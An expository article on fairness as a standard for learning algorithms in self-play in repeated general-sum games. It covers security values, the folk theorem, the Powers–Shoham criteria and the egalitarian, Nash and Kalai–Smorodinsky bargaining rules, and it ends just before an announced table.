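# Fairness as a Standard of Good Play in Repeated General-Sum Games, and What Self-Play Studies Show

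## What are repeated general-sum games and self-play?

A repeated game is a model from game theory in which parties face the same decision repeatedly and their choices affect one another. Examples include two firms that set their prices every week and two drivers who meet every morning at a narrow bridge. Researchers in multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning that studies several learning programs in a shared environment, use repeated games as a simple way to test algorithms. They want algorithms that play these games well, but "well" is surprisingly hard to define when the players' interests only partly conflict. One proposal is that a good algorithm should reach a fair outcome when its opponent is a copy of itself.

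### A single round

The stage game is the single-round game that the players repeat. Each of two players picks one action from a short list, simultaneously and without seeing the other's pick. The two picks form a joint action, which gives each player a payoff. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) uses the following stage game, here called Game A, as its running example. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

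| Game A | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| Player 1: D | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can add up to any total. The totals in Game A run from 0.6 at (D,D) to 1.9 at (C,D), so the players compete over how the total is divided but have a common interest in avoiding (D,D).

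If player 1 plays D, it gets 1.8 or 0.3, so it is sure of at least 0.3. If it plays C, it might get only 0.1, and mixing some C into its play lowers its payoff against an opponent who plays D. The most player 1 can guarantee itself, whatever player 2 does, is therefore 0.3. This is its security value, also called its maximin value because it is the maximum, over the player's own strategies, of the minimum payoff over the opponent's strategies. By the same reasoning, player 2's security value is also 0.3. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least its security value. A sensible player would refuse an outcome that gives it less.

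A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Game A has exactly one. Player 1 does better with D whether player 2 plays C (1.8 rather than 0.8) or D (0.3 rather than 0.1), and D is also always better for player 2. So both play D, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gets 0.3, no more than it could have guaranteed itself whatever the other did.

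Game theorists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no player can gain without another losing. (D,D) is not Pareto-efficient, because both players do much better under (C,C), which gives each of them 0.8. But efficiency alone is a weak reason to choose an outcome, since (D,C) is also Pareto-efficient and leaves player 2 with nothing. Tossou and colleagues therefore use Game A to argue that an algorithm should not settle for just any efficient outcome.

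The second table is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. In *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015), a driver who swerves alone loses face and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash.

| Chicken | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: swerve | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Player 1: straight | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

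A driver who swerves gets at least 0.25, but one who goes straight may get 0. Any chance of going straight lowers the driver's worst-case payoff, so each driver's security value is 0.25.

Chicken has three stage-game equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The swerver would drop from 0.25 to 0 by going straight, and the other driver would drop from 1 to 0.5 by swerving. In the third, both drivers randomise. If R is the payoff when both swerve, S is the payoff for swerving alone, T is the payoff for going straight alone, and a crash is worth 0, each driver swerves with probability S/(T+S−R) (*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, 2015). For the table above, this is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Against an opponent who swerves a third of the time, swerving and going straight both earn 1/3 on average, so neither driver has a reason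 to change. At these probabilities, they crash in four rounds out of nine on average.

Even in a single round of Chicken, it is unclear which equilibrium the players should expect. One common way to choose, taken from evolutionary biology, is to prefer a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once a whole population uses it. In Chicken this criterion selects the randomised equilibrium, in which the drivers sometimes crash, although both would do better if both swerved.

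### Many rounds

In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game round after round. They observe what happened in each round and can base each choice on everything that has happened so far. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. For example, "cooperate as long as the other player does" is a strategy in a repeated game, but it isn't possible in a single round because there are no earlier moves to respond to.

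The usual measure of success in this literature is the long-run average payoff. If a player receives r₁ in the first round, r₂ in the second, and so on, its payoff for the whole game is the limit of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T as the number of rounds T grows. No finite stretch of play affects this limit, so a player can lose badly for a thousand rounds and still have the same long-run average as one who never lost. Economists often prefer discounting, under which each round counts slightly less than the one before. Discounting is more realistic but makes the mathematics more complicated.

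Repetition also lets the players reach more outcomes. Suppose that in Game A they play (D,C) in odd rounds and (C,D) in even rounds. Player 1 averages (1.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95 and player 2 averages (0 + 1.8)/2 = 0.9. No cell of the table gives both players that much. Mutual C, usually presented as the good outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, gives each of them only 0.8. It is Pareto-efficient among the four joint actions, but not once the players can take turns.

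Alternation does the same for Chicken. If the drivers take turns going straight, each averages (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, against 0.5 when both always swerve. Drivers who randomise independently can't match this. If both swerve with the same probability p in every round, each expects 0.5p² + 1.25p(1−p), which reaches a maximum of about 0.52 at p = 5/6. Turn-taking earns more because it ensures that one driver goes straight exactly when the other swerves, which independent randomising can't do.

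Tossou and colleagues call such an arrangement a correlated policy, which is a single probability distribution over joint actions, known to both players, instead of a separate distribution over each player's actions. The players could coordinate using a public signal, such as a traffic light, or a shared count of the rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) observe in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that players can approximate any correlated strategy by playing its joint actions in sequence, each in proportion to its probability.

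The players also need not split the rounds equally. Playing (D,C) twice for each round of (C,D) would favour player 1 in Game A. In general, the players can reach any weighted average of the payoff pairs in the table, and these averages are called feasible. For Game A they fill a triangle with corners at (0.1, 1.8), (1.8, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), and mutual C lies inside it. Taking turns helps in other games too. In one of the four games in *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), which compares people with learning algorithms, the one-shot equilibrium gives each player 1/3, and alternation raises that to 0.5.

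### The folk theorem

Would self-interested players stick to such an arrangement? In Game A, player 2 has to play C in every odd round and collect nothing, when D would bring it 0.3 on the spot. The folk theorem answers the question, and the answer is generous. (Game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it, hence the name.) For average payoffs in an infinitely repeated game with two players, it reads:

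*A payoff pair is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least its security value.*

The "only if" half has a short proof. If a player were getting less than its security value, it could switch to the strategy that guarantees that value, so the original pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

The other half relies on threats. The lecture note *Proof of the Folk Theorem* first writes the target payoffs as a cycle of joint actions, each repeated as often as its weight requires. Both players follow the cycle until one departs from it, after which the other switches permanently to the action that holds the deviator's payoff as low as possible. In Game A that action is D. If player 2 takes its 0.3 in an odd round, player 1 plays D from then on, and player 2's long-run average falls from 0.9 to at most 0.3. In Chicken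 the punishing action is to go straight, which caps the other driver at 0.25. These caps equal the security values because, with two players, the lowest payoff one can hold the other to is the same as the payoff the other can guarantee itself. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) states this as minimax equals maximin. A player might not want to punish forever, and doesn't need to, because shorter punishments can also deter deviation.

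Alternation depends much more on threats in Game A than in Chicken. In Chicken, every round of the alternating pattern is already an equilibrium of the stage game, so the driver whose turn it is to swerve would do worse by going straight. In Game A, neither half of the pattern is a stage-game equilibrium, so the players would stop alternating without the threat.

This shows up when the players know which round is the last. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* give the standard example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly a million rounds, where the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. No one can be punished after the final round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies to Game A, because its only stage-game equilibrium gives each player the punishment payoff of 0.3.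 In Chicken, however, the drivers can keep taking turns through the last round. Discounting is less of an obstacle to cooperation than a known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that with two sufficiently patient players, any feasible payoffs strictly above the security values can still arise in equilibrium, even if punishing must be in the punisher's own interest.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it allows so many other equilibria that it does little to predict how players will behave. The equilibrium payoffs of Game A include (0.95, 0.9), but also (0.3, 0.3), which results when both players play D forever. Another equilibrium repeats a six-round cycle with five rounds of (D,C) and one of (C,D). It gives player 1 an average of about 1.52 and player 2 exactly 0.3, and no other arrangement would give player 2 more without giving player 1 less. At the other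 extreme, player 2 gets about 1.59 and player 1 gets 0.3, and a continuum of efficient equilibria lies between the two. In Chicken, the efficient equilibria are all the ways of splitting 1.25 that leave each driver with at least 0.25. The theorem also allows wasteful equilibria. Two drivers who both swerve in one round and crash in the next, forever, average 0.25 each, and this is an equilibrium if each threatens to go straight permanently should the other deviate.

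This difficulty in saying what counts as good play arises in general-sum games but not in zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the two players' security values add up to zero, and so does every feasible pair of payoffs, so only one pair gives both players what they can guarantee. Repeating the game doesn't change this, and a player who secures its maximin value has done all that a competent opponent will allow.

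### Self-play

Self-play means running an algorithm against an independently run copy of itself. The copies share a design but not a memory or a source of random numbers. In the setting of Tossou and colleagues, each one sees the actions and payoffs of every round. (In work on chess or Go the word more often refers to a method of training, in which a program improves by playing itself. Here it refers to a test.)

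Self-play is a practical test because many people will use a good algorithm, so it will eventually play against copies of itself. In *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) use the term "compatibility" for the requirement that copies of an algorithm do well, by some high benchmark, when they play one another.

Being identical can prevent two copies of an algorithm from taking turns in Chicken. If the algorithm uses no randomness and ignores which player it is, both copies make the same choice in the first round. They then see mirror-image histories, so they keep making the same choices. In every round they either both swerve or both crash, and they average at most 0.5 each. To reach 0.625 each by taking turns, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a random choice in the early rounds or a rule about who goes first.

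Researchers also disagree on the benchmark. DiGiovanni and Zell found targets ranging from convergence to any equilibrium of the stage game, through Pareto efficiency, to fairness in the sense of bargaining theory. One example of a fairness target is the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. Two copies that always play D against each other in Game A meet the equilibrium target but get only 0.3 each, when they could get three times as much by taking turns.

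## Why is maximising one's own payoff not enough as a standard?

Payoff is a good measure of a learning algorithm that acts alone in a fixed environment, because some way of acting earns the most and we can measure how close the algorithm gets to it. In a repeated game, the highest payoff available depends on the other player, and in self-play the other player is the designer's own algorithm. The argument for fairness starts from this difficulty, but some of its steps prove less than the conclusion needs.

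### No strategy is best against everyone

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, give an example in which no single strategy can do as well as possible against both of two opponents. The stage game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. One opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects forever. The other cooperates until the player *cooperates*, then defects forever. The best strategy is constant cooperation against the first, which earns 3 a round, and constant defection against the second, which earns 4. But the player must choose its first move without knowing which opponent it faces, and after a wrong choice it can earn at most 1 a round, whatever it learns later.

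The second opponent is contrived, and Powers and colleagues set such cases aside by judging an algorithm only on what it can still achieve after an initial period of exploration. A more ordinary difficulty is that opponents learn too. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate it with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
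| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player does better with Down in any single round, whatever the column player does. But an attentive opponent learns to play Left if the row player always plays Down, which gives the row player 2, and Right if it always plays Up, which gives it 3. Always playing Up looks like a mistake, but it teaches the opponent to play the action that is better for the row player. Against an opponent who plays Left regardless, always playing Up really is a mistake and lowers the row player's payoff by 1 a round.

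The opponent matters even in a zero-sum game. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody. Yet Shoham and colleagues observe that equilibrium players never win the international championships, which reward exploiting other people's habits. (The 2005 winner, who came out on top of a field of 495, said that he read his competitors' minds.)

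So a designer has to say which opponents the algorithm is for. Fairness becomes relevant only when the opponent is a copy of the algorithm.

### The Powers–Shoham criteria

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed separate requirements for different opponents. The designer names a target class, such as players who draw their action from the same distribution in every round. The algorithm must earn nearly as much as the best response would against any member of that class (*targeted optimality*). It must earn nearly its security value against any opponent (*safety*), and it must do well against itself (*compatibility*). "Nearly" means within any chosen margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm must meet these requirements within a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes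 and the range of payoffs.

All of these requirements concern payoffs. Bowling and Veloso had earlier proposed that the learner must settle on a stationary policy, one that ignores past play. Powers and Shoham found this hard to justify because it rules out taking turns in Chicken.

Powers and Shoham thought an algorithm should have to do more in self-play than play a best response to its copy, which is all that adding it to its own target class would require. Two copies that always defect are best responses to each other, and a designer who chooses both sides should be able to do better than that. Powers and Shoham's own first version was not much stronger. It required each copy to earn at least what it would get in its worst stage-game equilibrium, leaving out equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for both players. This minimum is 0.3 in Game A and 0.25 in Chicken, no more than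 the security value in either game.

Powers and colleagues later replaced this with Pareto efficiency over the outcomes of the game. The new version excludes mutual defection in Game A, but it allows every efficient split that gives each player at least its security value. One algorithm in the same paper meets every criterion and can still produce a lopsided result. Its copies look for the joint plan with the largest total payoff that gives each copy at least its security value. In Game A, that plan is the efficient equilibrium most favourable to player 2, with payoffs of 0.3 for player 1 and about 1.59 for player 2.

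If infinitely many outcomes meet the criterion, a designer can't use the criterion alone to decide which one to aim for. In *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2020) propose using fairness to decide. They keep the safety requirement but replace efficiency in self-play with the unique solution of a bargaining problem, in which players get their security values if they fail to agree. They choose the egalitarian solution, citing its uniqueness and its connection to ideas of justice.

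A minimum standard can reasonably allow more than one outcome, and Powers and colleagues describe all formal requirements, including their own, as "merely baseline guarantees". But whoever writes the algorithm still has to pick one outcome for it to play, and if the standard doesn't settle which, they will choose by convenience.

### Other benchmarks in Game A

A simpler benchmark might be enough. The table shows the outcomes that several of them produce in Game A. The third row is the rule described above. Tossou and colleagues make most of these comparisons.

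| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-game equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Largest sum | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Largest sum that respects security values | 0.3 | 1.59 |
| An arbitrary efficient outcome, (D,C) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Egalitarian solution | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Letting the players correlate their actions within a round doesn't improve on the stage-game equilibrium, because the only correlated equilibrium is also mutual D. Playing (C,D) forever gives the largest sum of payoffs, but player 1 would be better off walking away.

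Maximising the sum is still common in this research, and for some purposes it is right. Shoham and colleagues argue that much of the field's confusion arises because researchers don't say what their learning algorithms are for. They distinguish five purposes: computing properties of a game, describing how people or animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling a system through many local controllers, and earning a high reward for one agent among independent others. A company that owns both players in Game A has the fourth purpose, so it should choose the outcome with the total of 1.9, regardless of how that total is split between them.

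The Powers–Shoham criteria are meant for the fifth purpose, where each agent has its own interests. Fairness in self-play fits only partly, because the players act for different people but one designer writes them both, as in a control problem.

Another candidate is external regret, the gap between what an algorithm earned and what the best single action would have earned *against the same sequence of opposing moves*. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average shortfall vanishes in the long run against every opponent. Many algorithms achieve this, and game theorists have studied the property since the 1950s, sometimes under the name "universal consistency".

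However, an opponent who reacts would not have made the same moves if the player had acted differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an opponent might play Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then repeating the player's previous move. A player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, but has a regret of 1 a round because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 4. A player who always defects earns 1 a round after the first and has no regret. A designer who minimised external regret would therefore prefer the player who earns a third as much. Powers and Shoham conclude that the only universally consistent strategy here is to keep defecting.

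Turn-taking in Game A also leaves both players with regret. Player 1 averages 0.95 but would have averaged 1.05 by playing D in every round against player 2's recorded moves. Player 2 averages 0.9 and could also have averaged 1.05. This regret persists however long they play, whereas two players stuck at 0.3 have none.

Powers and Shoham trace this flaw to the origins of no-regret learning in games with large populations, where one player's behaviour has little effect on what its future opponents do. It still makes sense there, and it protects a player against strangers at least as well as the safety criterion does. But having no regret is a poor standard for judging play between two copies of the same algorithm that will keep meeting.

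A stronger notion of regret takes the other player's reactions into account. DiGiovanni and Zell explain that it is hard to use in self-play because one would have to know the best response to one's own algorithm, whose behaviour depends on the whole history of the game. They describe a compromise: fix a target payoff in advance, such as the egalitarian payoff, and count any shortfall from it as regret. This makes regret usable, but someone still has to choose the target.

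### Would people adopt the algorithm?

Shoham and colleagues also ask why so much of the literature studies self-play, and whether the reason is only technical convenience. The best available answer comes from DiGiovanni and Zell, who point out that if several people are to use an algorithm, each will want it to earn as much as cooperation allows. What counts as optimal in self-play therefore depends on the standards of the users the designer hopes to attract.

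Suppose a designer offers an algorithm for Game A that gives player 1 a payoff of 0.3 and player 2 a payoff of 1.59. People in player 2's position will like it, but people in player 1's position can get 0.3 without it, so some of them will run something else. Player 2 then loses the 1.59, which depends on player 1's cooperation. So even users who care only about their own payoff have a reason to want an algorithm that the other side will accept.

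This is a good argument against leaving one player with nothing to gain, but a weaker one for equality. A split of 0.6 for player 1 and 1.27 for player 2 gives player 1 twice their security value, and a user in that position might well accept it. The argument requires only that each user gets enough to make the algorithm worth adopting, and a wide range of unequal splits meets that condition.

It also assumes that a user who doesn't adopt the algorithm gets their security value. The user may do better by exploiting people who have adopted it. Powers and colleagues use Chicken to show that their own criteria have this problem. A driver who knows that the opponent's algorithm satisfies the safety criterion can go straight in every round. The opponent then has to swerve to secure 0.25, and the driver gets 1. Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never form a learning equilibrium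 in this game, because either user would gain by switching.

Exploiting opponents can also hurt the exploiter, though. Powers and Shoham ran a tournament over a large collection of games, with matches of 200,000 rounds each, scored on the last 20,000. Two entrants were versions of Bully, a strategy that commits to the action that is best for itself once the opponent has adapted. The more flexible version did well against the learning algorithms. It even beat Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, which always gave way to it in games like Chicken. But when each entrant played itself, the two versions of Bully finished near the bottom. Bullying therefore works well only while most other players are not bullies. The strength of the adoption argument depends on how often users expect to meet a copy of the algorithm they choose, which none of these papers estimates.

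### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

A different defence of fairness comes from moral philosophy and economics. Ken Binmore, a British game theorist, argues that human fairness norms exist because of the folk theorem. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he claims that these norms evolved to select one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria of the repeated game our ancestors played. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* breaks his reasoning into steps. Only equilibria last as social conventions. Efficient equilibria tend to spread, because groups compete and people copy what works. Many conventions are both stable and efficient, and fairness determines which of them people use.

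*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) argues that when people settle an everyday matter fairly, they are coordinating on the deal they would have made if chance were to assign their roles afterwards. It traces this practice to food sharing, which insured animals against hunger. A hunter who doesn't know whether tomorrow's hunt will succeed has a selfish reason to favour a rule under which the lucky share with the unlucky.

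Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, reproduces an example of Binmore's that shows what is at stake. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they miss each other, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places stand out:

| Place | Adam | Eve | Why choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Equal gains over missing each other (24 each) |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Largest product of the gains |
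| 8 | 40 | 18 | Largest sum |

A respectable principle supports each of the three places. Adam prefers the eighth and Eve the sixth, but either of them would be far better off at any of the three than at home. If each goes to their preferred place on principle, they end up with 2 and 4.

A shared rule is enough for coordination, even if it isn't fair. Driving on the left, for example, is no fairer than driving on the right. Two copies of an algorithm have the same code, so both can follow "whoever is listed as player 1 gets its favourite efficient outcome" as easily as "equalise the gains". Ślepowroński makes a similar objection to Binmore, who says little about other ways of coordinating, such as hierarchies and markets. *Virtual bargaining* offers another selection rule, under which players should choose the equilibrium they would agree on if they could talk openly, and that equilibrium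 need not be equal.

The payoffs in Game A support the objection. Suppose a user will play many such games against copies and will be player 1 half the time. The user averages about 0.93 under the egalitarian rule, 0.91 if player 1 always gets its favourite outcome, and 0.94 if the copies maximise the sum while respecting security values. Mutual defection gives it 0.3. Following any of these efficient rules instead of defecting therefore raises the user's average by about 0.6 a round, while the choice between them changes it by about 0.03. A selfish user would choose to maximise the sum without the security constraint, which averages 0.95, if it could trust whoever was player 1 to accept 0.1.

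That last condition matters because player 1 does better by defecting, so someone has to enforce the largest sum. Ślepowroński reports that in Binmore's theory, too, whether this kind of bargaining leads to a utilitarian or an egalitarian contract depends on whether there is outside enforcement. Fairness matters most to users who will always be player 1, or who will play only one very long game, because they can't count on their luck evening out.

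Fairness may also make coordination faster. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell simulates pairs of players who divide 10 units in each of 50 rounds. Each player demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units, and if the demands add up to more than 10, neither gets anything. The players learn by fictitious play, meaning they best respond to the mix of demands they have seen so far. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players subtract from it a penalty proportional to the difference between the two shares. The table gives a player's average total over the 50 rounds with a mild penalty (a quarter of the difference).

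| | Against a selfish player | Against a fair-minded player |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

A fair-minded player collects more material payoff than a selfish one, whether the opponent is selfish or fair-minded. Two fair-minded players settled on compatible demands in fewer than three rounds, while two selfish players needed about six. Fair-minded players rarely make clashing demands of each other because 5 is the best demand for each of them under most beliefs about the other side. When a fair-minded player meets a selfish one, the selfish player is more likely to end up accepting the small share.

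This gives a self-interested user a reason to prefer fairness to some other shared rule. An equal split doesn't require the players to work out who is who, which is an advantage when they are identical. But the result depends on the setting, in which both players have the same options, half of the total is one of the three possible demands, and fictitious play can't make threats. The selfish players are only learners that give equality no weight, and they don't include a bully that demands 7.5 in every round.

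### Why would the stronger player agree?

The egalitarian solution equalises players' advantages, which are their gains over their security values. A player that can guarantee itself more without an agreement therefore also gets more under one. Positions are often unequal, and this partly answers the objection that an equal split looks like a poor deal for the stronger player, because the solution already accounts for strength that comes from a good fallback.

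Strength can also take another form. DiGiovanni and Zell describe two friends who get nothing unless they agree on one of the outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 5), or on a lottery over them. The first friend can gain at most 1 and the second can gain 5. To equalise their gains, they have to choose (1, 0) with probability 5/6 and (0, 5) with probability 1/6, which gives each of them about 0.83. The second friend gives up most of its possible gain so that the first can get nearly all of its own. Together they get 1.67 out of a possible 5.

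DiGiovanni and Zell reply that the second friend also has much more to lose if talks break down, so the first friend's threat to walk away is strong. That is true, but it shows only that the first friend can ask for something. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains, would give the first friend 0.5 and the second 2.5, and the second friend would surely find that easier to accept. Nothing said so far about coordination or adoption gives a reason to prefer the first division to the second. The adoption argument may even favour the second, since a designer who wants users on both sides must avoid offending the ones with the most at stake.

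Research on human fairness doesn't assume that fair means equal either. Binmore (2001) cites experiments in which social psychologists found that people tend to equalise the ratio of each person's gain to that person's "worth". *On the evolutionary origins of equity* criticises most evolutionary models for treating fairness and equality as the same thing. It cites a result by Ehud Kalai, the economist who proposed the egalitarian solution, that bargainers keep their gains in fixed proportions from one situation to the next. Kalai admitted that finding the right proportions was the harder problem. The paper proposes that they depend on each individual's other opportunities, so someone who could easily find another partner gets a larger share.

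Unequal weights might win over the stronger player, but they make the idea of fairness much less definite. In Binmore's theory, each person's payoffs are multiplied by a "social index" before they are compared, and the indices come from a society's culture, which in turn reflects its distribution of power. Ślepowroński notes that suitable indices could make any of the ten meeting places the fair one. Critics such as Christoph Schmidt-Petri object that the outcome may then have very little to do with equality of any kind. Designers of algorithms face a smaller version of the same problem. If player 1's payoffs in Game A are in pounds and player 2's are in pence, "equal gains" has no meaning without an exchange rate, and two copies of an algorithm will reach the same outcome only if they use the same rate.

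## Which division of the gains counts as fair?

Two players may both want a fair share of the gains from cooperation but disagree about what share is fair. Cooperative bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, expresses such competing views as precise rules. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every payoff pair the players can reach together, and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which gives the payoffs they get without an agreement. A bargaining rule picks one feasible pair for every problem.

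Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that one can read a bargaining rule as either a prediction of what bargainers will agree to or an arbitrator's advice. Someone who writes an algorithm for self-play is closer to an arbitrator.

### Four rules

Let g₁ = u₁ − d₁ and g₂ = u₂ − d₂ be the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules apply only to outcomes in which neither gain is negative.

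- The egalitarian rule maximises min(g₁, g₂), the smaller of the two gains.
- The Nash rule maximises the product g₁ × g₂.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after two economists, first finds the largest gain each player could hope for, m₁ and m₂. It then maximises min(g₁/m₁, g₂/m₂), which normally gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain.
- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum u₁ + u₂. It ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a player with less than it would get by refusing.

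The two friends from the previous section can choose (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 5) or a lottery over them, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point. Every efficient agreement is a lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 5). If p is the probability of (1, 0), the first friend expects p and the second expects 5(1 − p). As before, equal gains require p = 5/6. The product of the gains is largest at p = 1/2. The friends' best possible gains are 1 and 5, so they get fractions p and 1 − p of those gains, which are also equal at p = 1/2. The sum of the gains is 5 − 4p, which is largest at p = 0. The table compares these results with those for Game A, where the disagreement point is the security values of 0.3.

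| Rule | Two friends | Game A |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Nash | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.91, 0.94 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.91, 0.94 |
| Utilitarian | 0, 5 | 0.1, 1.8 |

In Game A, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give almost the same division because the players' positions are nearly symmetric. In Chicken, all three give the same division, 0.625 to each player. An experiment that uses only symmetric games therefore can't show which of these rules a pair of learners follows.

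The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree in both columns because the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line between the players' best outcomes. They can differ when the line bends. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is √t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash rule sets t = 1/3, with payoffs of 0.67 and 0.58. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules set t = 0.38, which gives both sides 0.62.

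If the candidate's payoff were t instead of √t, all three rules would set the tariff at 1/2. The square root means the candidate dislikes risk, which lowers the tariff it gets. Kıbrıs cites a general result that, under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a player gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, but it is odd for an arbitrator to favor a player because its opponent dislikes risk.

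### From conditions to rules

Instead of arguing for a formula directly, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed conditions that any reasonable agreement should meet and showed that only one rule meets them all. Economists call such conditions axioms. Besides efficiency, Nash's axioms are:

- *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get the same payoff.
- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the players reach.
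- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the players would choose an outcome from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

The proof starts by choosing units, as scale invariance allows, so that the payoffs are (0, 0) for disagreement and (1, 1) for the outcome with the largest product. No feasible outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric region where no sum exceeds 2, and efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1) as the choice in that region. Independence means the players still choose (1, 1) when the extra outcomes are removed.

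Nash described symmetry in this argument as expressing equal bargaining skill, which has little to do with justice. He also assumed that both bargainers were highly rational and knew each other's tastes. He still called the results "fair bargains". In his example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash doesn't treat this as unequal, because he has no common unit for comparing Bill's pleasure with Jack's. When the bargainers can also pay each other money, and money measures each one's gain, his rule gives them equal profits.

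The independence axiom is the controversial one. If a new restriction rules out every outcome that gives the second friend more than 2.5, the Nash rule still selects (0.5, 2.5). The second friend then gets its best possible payoff, while the first gets only half of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to (0.67, 1.67), where each gets two thirds of its best payoff.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived their rule by replacing the independence axiom with *individual monotonicity*, as Kıbrıs explains. Under this axiom, a player should not lose when new outcomes become available, as long as the other player's best possible payoff stays the same.

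The Nash rule fails this condition. Suppose two players can have (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or mixtures of these, and get nothing if they don't agree. The Nash rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) then becomes available, the rule picks that instead, because the product of the two payoffs is 0.7 rather than 0.56. Player 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.7, although the players could now give player 2 more than 0.75 while player 1 still gets 0.75. With the new option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player 0.77.

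The egalitarian rule goes further. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, relied on *strong monotonicity*, under which nobody loses when the feasible set grows, even if the new outcomes favour only one side. Suppose the players can already have (1, 1), which is the best outcome for both, and then (0, 5) becomes available:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
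| Nash | 1, 1 | 0.63, 2.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1, 1 | 0.56, 2.78 |
| Utilitarian | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |

Every rule except the egalitarian one leaves player 1 worse off than if nobody had found the new outcome. This is a practical argument for strong monotonicity, since a player who may lose from a discovery has a reason to prevent it. But the egalitarian rule makes no use of an opportunity worth 5 to player 2.

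Kıbrıs proves that the egalitarian rule is the only one that combines strong monotonicity with symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and gains that don't change when a constant is added to a player's payoffs. In the proof, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and x is the largest gain that both players can have at once. If the feasible set is only the square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (x, x), symmetry and weak efficiency require the rule to choose (x, x). By strong monotonicity, restoring the other outcomes can't reduce either player's payoff, so each still gets at least x. If (x, x) is efficient in the full set, the rule must choose it.

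The table below shows which axioms each rule meets. In it, the egalitarian rule has no tie-breaking, and the utilitarian rule is assumed to treat the players alike when several outcomes have the same sum.

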